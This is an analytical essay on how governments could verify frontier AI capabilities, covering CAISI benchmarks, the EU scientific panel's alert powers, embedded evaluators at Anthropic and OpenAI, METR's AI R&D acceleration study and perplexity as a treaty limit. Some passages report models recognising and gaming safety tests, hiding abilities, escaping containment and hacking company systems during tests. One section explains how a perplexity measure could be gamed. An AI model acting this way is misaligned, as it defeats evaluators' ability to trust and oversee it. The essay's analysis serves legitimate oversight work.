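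GLM-5.2 scored three points higher in this exercise than the 21.4% CAISI had published for the same benchmark earlier that month, with a margin of error of only 0.9. A different set-up could easily cause the difference. A gap that size would matter when ranking similar models or if a treaty set a limit at a particular score, but it is small compared with the 44 points between Kimi K3 and the leading American models.

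### Can other countries believe the results?

Another government with enough computing power could check much of CAISI's work on Chinese models by repeating the tests. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran it on its own servers, and the report gives the settings. CAISI first reproduced some of Z.ai's own scores to confirm that it had set up the model properly. Eight of the nine benchmarks in the main results are public.

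The tests of American models are much harder to repeat. CAISI tested these models with the companies' outer safeguards turned off, to measure their full ability, while outsiders get versions with the safeguards on. One of the models it tested for the GLM-5.2 report was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected organisations. In the joint test of Kimi K3, the two institutes did not even name the American models they used for comparison (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A sceptical government can thus confirm that a Chinese model scored 32% but must take the American 76% on trust, which is a serious weakness in a report about the gap between the two.

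China's nearest counterpart to these institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of universities and research institutions formed in 2025. If it tested the leading American models in the same way, it would have a harder job than CAISI because it could not download them. It would have to use the public versions, whose safeguards would probably lower their scores on hacking tasks.

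Publishing the methods in full would help but would not settle every dispute. If CAISI released the PortBench tasks, outsiders could look for unfair questions, but developers could also train on them. A better option would be to give the tasks in confidence to an institute in a country both sides can tolerate, have it run the models separately, and publish both sets of scores. In the network's first joint exercise, three institutes tested the same model, but only on public benchmarks. Kimi K3 would have been a good candidate for an exercise with secret tasks and more countries, because it is an open-weight model that anyone can run.

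Replication also can't correct a mistake that every laboratory makes. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising that they were being tested to doing so almost as often as American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning, for example, included a comment that a scenario was probably fictional. If a model behaves better because it recognises a test, ten institutes could run the test and all get the same misleading result.

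Despite these problems, a third country can reasonably believe that Chinese models were behind the American leaders in hacking in mid-2026. It has less reason to trust an exact estimate of how many months behind they were, or conclusions about the danger of using foreign AI. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes the American AI industry and can restrict its exports, and readers cannot tell whether CAISI would publish a result that embarrassed the department.

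### Sixty experts for Brussels

The EU's panel exists to help enforce the AI Act. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows it up to 60 members, who serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms. The European Commission chose them after a public call for applications that closed in September 2025. It announced the appointments in June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

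At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which apply many EU rules. Each of these 30 countries should have between one and three members if it has suitable candidates. The list published by the European Commission includes 49 members from these countries, one more than the minimum, with at least one from every country except Liechtenstein. The other 11 include two Americans and one Chinese national. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, is also a member.

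The EU panel's rules on independence are stricter than the UN panel's. No member may work for a company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The four employees of large American technology companies on the UN panel would not qualify. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) asked candidates to declare jobs, consultancies and research funding from the previous five years, as well as current investments and relevant interests of close relatives. The Commission publishes these declarations. A researcher who left an AI company the month before applying could still join, but the published declaration would list that job.

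### How an alert works

The panel's strongest power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel can send one if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the Act's strictest obligations. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations meets those conditions.

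A majority of the members must vote for an alert, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks from when it considers the alert complete to decide whether to act on it or close it, so it can gain time by asking for more evidence. It can demand documents, evaluate the model, or ask the company to take measures.

The panel cannot itself demand evidence from companies. The member leading a task, called the rapporteur, can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request information from a company if at least a third of the panel agrees. The rapporteur must show that the task would be impossible without the information. The AI Office can refuse, but must give reasons. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the task's contributors (normally two) may see the company's answers, and only for a limited time.

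This protects trade secrets, but if an alert depended on confidential documents, most members would have to rely on the judgement of three colleagues when voting on it. The regulation requires the panel's opinions and recommendations to be public, with exceptions for confidential material and the EU's strategic interests, but its list of things to publish does not mention alerts. The public might not find out if the panel sent an alert and the AI Office closed it.

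The rules on pay also favour work that the Commission wants done. Rapporteurs and contributors are paid for tasks that the AI Office requests. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the regulation provides no payment for this beyond expenses.

The AI Office also provides the panel's secretariat, together with the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The secretariat manages members' conflicts of interest, and the panel can adopt rules of procedure only with the secretariat's agreement. The members recommend a chair, but the Commission appoints the chair. This arrangement is probably harmless for most advisory work, but it is less suitable for alerts, because the office that might have missed a danger helps run the body that is supposed to point it out.

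### The panel's first months

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI had just disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic had announced that its models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* (Financial Express) reports that both companies told the Commission before they told the public, and that the AI Office was getting 38 more staff.

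The scientific panel held a special meeting on these incidents on 9 October, more than two months later. By then, the UN panel had published its brief on the Hugging Face attack. The EU's experts suggested questions for the AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The UN panel, which has no legal powers, could not have contributed in this way. The companies had to list every case in which a model had broken out of containment, say whether it had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since.

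The panel first met in person on 23 November and discussed what to work on, including model evaluations, cyber risks and loss of control. The Commission's account mentions no alert. A slow start is understandable for a body appointed in June, and there was less need for a warning because the companies had reported the incidents themselves. A danger that neither the companies nor the AI Office had noticed would be a better test of the panel.

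The AI Act may not cover incidents like these. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to models that escape while a company is still testing them. If it doesn't, the panel might have no legal way to get information about models that companies have built but not released, which are the ones negotiators know least about.

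Three campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argue in an open letter that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Act already lets the Commission appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, and these members would have a chance to check such claims directly.

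### Access, secrecy and political control

CAISI and the EU panel have nearly opposite strengths.

| | CAISI | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Access to companies' unreleased models or internal data | Agreements with the companies | Legal demands by the Commission, if the AI Office agrees |
| What outsiders can check | Scores, settings and most benchmarks | Members' interests and rules of procedure |
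| What stays secret | Some test questions and the identity of some American models | Information from companies |
| Who controls it | The Secretary of Commerce | The Commission, which can dismiss members who break the rules |
| Main companies examined in public so far | Chinese | American |

CAISI depends on companies' cooperation, but it can test models before their release. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) reports that three more developers agreed to such tests in May 2026. It suggests that the Trump administration gave up its hands-off approach because of Anthropic's Mythos model. The agreements may be less voluntary than they look, since a company has good reason to cooperate with a department that can disable its models.

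Political control is more direct in Washington. A cabinet secretary changed the American institute's name and purpose within months of taking office, and the institute's work now follows a presidential plan. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has published no records of its AI consortium's meetings or results. The consortium had about 280 member organisations. The EU's experts have more protection, because the Commission would need to amend a regulation to change their terms and can dismiss them only on set grounds, such as breaking rules on independence or confidentiality.

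But the Commission is also a negotiator. Uuk recounts a Financial Times report that the Commission renewed its push for a global AI agreement after Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November 2026. American officials could therefore object that the panel serves the other side in those talks, much as Chinese officials can object to CAISI.

Secrecy also limits how much the EU panel can help an international assessment, because its members are not allowed to share confidential information they learn through its work. If Bengio saw OpenAI's answers as a rapporteur on the EU panel, he could not use them in the UN panel's next report. The UN panel can more easily cite CAISI's published scores, even though they come from the US government, which voted against appointing the UN panel's members.

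## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

The EU's experts can see a company's confidential information only if the AI Office agrees to request it, and they cannot share it. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit private evaluators, who work inside the companies for weeks or months and publish some of what they find. These evaluators probably know more about unreleased models than any international body does, but the companies choose them and can redact their reports before publication.

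### What a committee would need to see

To judge unreleased models, an international committee would first have to learn which ones exist. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR's latest study of Anthropic covered three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. A committee that asked only about the company's next release could have missed two of them.

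The committee would then need to run the models without their outer safeguards, read their written reasoning, and have enough computing time to elicit their abilities properly. To estimate how fast abilities are changing, it would also need results from earlier models and records of how the company trained them. And it would need to talk to staff, because the records may not show which tests the company skipped.

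| Level of access | What an outsider can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | What a released model does with its safeguards on | Anyone with an account |
| Early versions | What a model can do shortly before its release | Outside tests of OpenAI's models since GPT-4 |
| Internal models and their reasoning | What the company's own staff can already use | METR's exercise with four companies, early 2026 |
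| Training and research records | How fast models are improving, and perhaps why | METR's study of Anthropic, August to October 2026 |
| Employee-like access | What staff know that the records leave out | METR's team at Anthropic, announced in October 2026 |

Evaluators gained most of this access recently. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an earlier post on the Alignment Forum, said that METR had only tried out informal procedures with companies and had no formal arrangements for access. By February 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were giving METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, with the exceptions it notes, redactions removed nothing important to the evaluators' conclusions.

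More access makes an evaluator's assessment better informed but harder for others to check. For example, other laboratories can't repeat an interview with an Anthropic engineer the way they can repeat a test on a public model.

### Anthropic's terms for METR

In a September essay that called for slower AI development, Dario Amodei also promised to embed evaluators at Anthropic. The talks over terms were difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

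On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague. The six have no access to customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. The six are separated even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

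METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may tell the public whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

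Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners work for a public authority and the bank cannot make them leave, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation.

### OpenAI's narrower agreements

Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but the four agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November give them less access than that. Three cover alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) or how OpenAI checks it. The fourth covers the inner workings of models during training.

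| Assessor | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the employees they can talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful behaviour) | One training run; a broader review of monitoring still needs agreement |
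| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first; no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

None of the four is assigned to estimate how capable OpenAI's unreleased models are, which is what negotiators would most want to know. Their reports could still help. For example, if an evaluator finds that a model hides its abilities during tests, negotiators have a good reason to distrust the company's scores.

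OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Apollo's terms, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, do not let OpenAI remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But OpenAI can remove the evidence behind a conclusion, and it can also withhold data from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

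The rule on conversations with staff is stricter. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that information was missing but could not tell whether it mattered.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors at OpenAI seem able to talk to employees. None can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to make its own deeper. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

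Some employees may hesitate to speak openly with outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this, and OpenAI told the Associated Press that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. Whoever is right, employees will probably remember the case when deciding what to tell an evaluator.

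### Who pays and who can leave

METR relies on donations instead of payment from the companies it assesses, and it is well funded. In August it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. By comparison, the British government's second contract for the International AI Safety Report was worth £720,000.

Anthropic pays Accenture, a consultancy whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic also acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator with that much at stake has a strong reason to keep its client happy. Accenture's staff also advise international bodies,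 and one chaired the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons' working group on AI in 2025.

Goodfire has a different conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. That history and the possibility of another offer make Goodfire an awkward choice to evaluate OpenAI.

Both AI companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to accept independent assessment. It does not commit them to a particular evaluator, so either company could let its agreement with a critical evaluator lapse and hire a friendlier one. The agreements with Apollo and Transluce will expire within months. Large donations to METR protect it from losing income if a company drops it, but it would still lose the access that makes its work valuable.

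### Measuring the speed of research at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the best example of what such access can produce. The work began before the October agreement and was separate from it. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from using AI in research, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

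METR's staff worked on these questions from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz's summary, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists the evidence they saw:

- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers
- records of computing power and of how efficiently Anthropic used it
- staff numbers, and which people had contributed to which advances
- the amount of code written and the money spent on running AI agents
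- about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded some sensitive topics

Anthropic withheld information from METR in a small number of cases. METR also relied on the company for more than access. Two Anthropic researchers met with METR frequently, collected data and did some of the analysis, though METR could hardly have understood the records without their help.

METR estimates that AI progress has sped up by a factor of 1.9 since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Considering all the evidence they had seen, most of the METR staff on the project put the factor at about two for well-specified tasks, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three. That is a wide range for negotiators, because two years at the new speed would bring 2.6 years of progress at the old speed if the factor is 1.3, and six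 years if it is three.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the change. According to Infobae, it attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. The gap between 12 and two is a good reason to let outsiders see the other records, since an evaluator who had only interviewed staff might have reported a much larger speed-up.

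The conclusion depended heavily on unreleased models. Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress with a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model. The newer internal models rule out that reading. A foreign government that tested every model on the market could therefore have missed the acceleration.

### What the redactions removed

METR's report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than it has under the October agreement. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that they depended on missing material. METR also added a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss.

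Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drove the speed-up would give competitors a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about.

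His argument is reasonable, but it creates a serious problem for international assessment. The competitors he had in mind presumably include Chinese companies, and an international committee would have Chinese members. The evidence that would best persuade a rival government would often also help its own developers the most.

### What a foreign government could conclude

A foreign government could reasonably believe that Anthropic's models were improving faster on tasks with checkable answers. METR has contradicted the company before. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and expected Anthropic to change the public version as a result. On the day the acceleration study came out, METR also published a review in which it found that the August risk report had understated the speed-up.

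A later filing by Anthropic offers some confirmation. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of progress through AI, which METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had already crossed. Five days after the study, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, though it based this on the progress it expected, not on what it had observed from current models. A filing deserves more trust than a blog post because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors.

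But investors may also welcome news that a company is progressing twice as fast, so the study does not prove that Anthropic would tolerate a finding that threatened its business. A suspicious government could read the study as advertising, although the finding was awkward for Amodei, who was calling for a slowdown at the time.

The explanation for the acceleration is harder for outsiders to accept. In its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence allowed several plausible interpretations and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should. The forecast is weaker still. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study, and it was not confident in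 the result. The published version omits this analysis.

The study also covers only one company, so a government could not use it to estimate the speed of research at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, let alone set a limit for all of them. Citing "twice as fast" in a negotiation would be risky without mentioning that METR was measuring tasks a computer can grade, or that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow.

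### A treaty limit based on predicting text

Limits on AI would need a measure that every company could apply. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going beyond one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

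Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each new word, gives every possible word a probability. If the *N* words that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gave the next four correct words probabilities of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 256^(1/4), or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model that gave each correct word a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on ability would be a perplexity that companies agreed not to go below.

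The measure has advantages for a treaty. It takes little computation and does not depend on anyone's judgement of whether an answer is good. Testers can also use text written after the model's training ended, so they never run out of new questions. The measure is less prone to saturation than benchmarks are, because a model can nearly always get a little better at predicting new text.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. He is a credible critic because he co-wrote *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which showed that this kind of measure improves predictably with computing power.

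The last objection is the most serious. Developers first train a model to predict text, which lowers its perplexity directly. They then use reinforcement learning to make it better at completing tasks, which can add a lot of ability without improving its predictions. A company at the limit could therefore keep making its model better at hacking or research while its perplexity stayed the same. It would also shift effort to a stage of training that has been difficult to supervise. When METR and Redwood Research began testing OpenAI's internal monitoring in the summer of 2026, the company was not monitoring any of its reinforcement learning runs, though it has since begun to.

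### What an assessor would have to check

Gaming the measure could be very simple. The better model above gives each correct word a probability of 1/2. If its developer adjusted the output to lower that probability to 1/4, with every other word lower still, the perplexity would double to 4. The model would still rank the same words first and could give the same answers. To confirm that nobody had altered the probabilities, an assessor would need access to the model itself, not just its reported scores.

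The assessor would also have to choose the unit of text. Models process text in pieces called tokens rather than whole words, and companies divide text differently. Suppose two models give a 100-character passage the same total probability, 2^−40. If one model divides the passage into 20 tokens, its perplexity is 2^(40/20), or 4. If the other divides it into 25, its perplexity is 2^(40/25), or about 3. The second model looks better, although it predicts the passage no more accurately. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives both models the same score, 0.4 bits per character.

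Making sure that the company has submitted the right model is harder. The company might submit an early version and then continue training it, or leave out a stronger model that only its staff use. To rule this out, an assessor would need a complete list of training runs and some way to compare it with records of computing power. Anthropic considers these records too sensitive to publish.

Even with honest figures, negotiators would not know where to set the limit. A perplexity of 3 does not correspond to a particular skill, and two models with the same perplexity may differ greatly in what they can do after further training. The measure could be useful as one of several warning signs, alongside direct tests of dangerous abilities, but it would be a poor sole basis for a limit.

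### Could an international body get this access?

Britain has come closest to making an international proposal. On the same day as OpenAI's announcement, the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), in which Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact". Britain wants to negotiate it during its 2027 G20 presidency. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, beneficial uses of AI, and independent checks.

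"Independent checks" could range from a consultant's review to an inspection by an international team with access to training records. Britain does not yet appear to have published a draft that settles who would do the checks, who would pay for them, or whether a company could refuse. Those details matter more than the principle, which Anthropic and OpenAI have already accepted in the White House accord. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law. Companies may therefore not face a British legal duty to open their records any time soon.

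A committee with such access would also have to keep secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by codename. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An international body that held the secrets of several leading developers would tempt attackers much more, including the governments that nominated its members.

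Governments could reduce the risk by relying on evaluators who already have access to AI companies. METR works with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office. An international committee could ask such an evaluator to answer a fixed set of questions about several companies and report only the answers. But an American nonprofit like METR assessing American companies would not satisfy every government. The answers would be easier to believe if a second team, from a country outside the rivalry, examined the same records separately, though the companies would have to agree to give it access.

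Mowshowitz supports a different route, the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Congress could then read METR's full report, but other governments could not, so the United States would know even more than its negotiating partners about what AI can do. The Manchester Compact could narrow that gap, because China, India and Russia belong to the G20 but not to the network of AI institutes. But the G20 works by consensus, so Britain would need the agreement of the United States, which is home to the companies whose records matter most.
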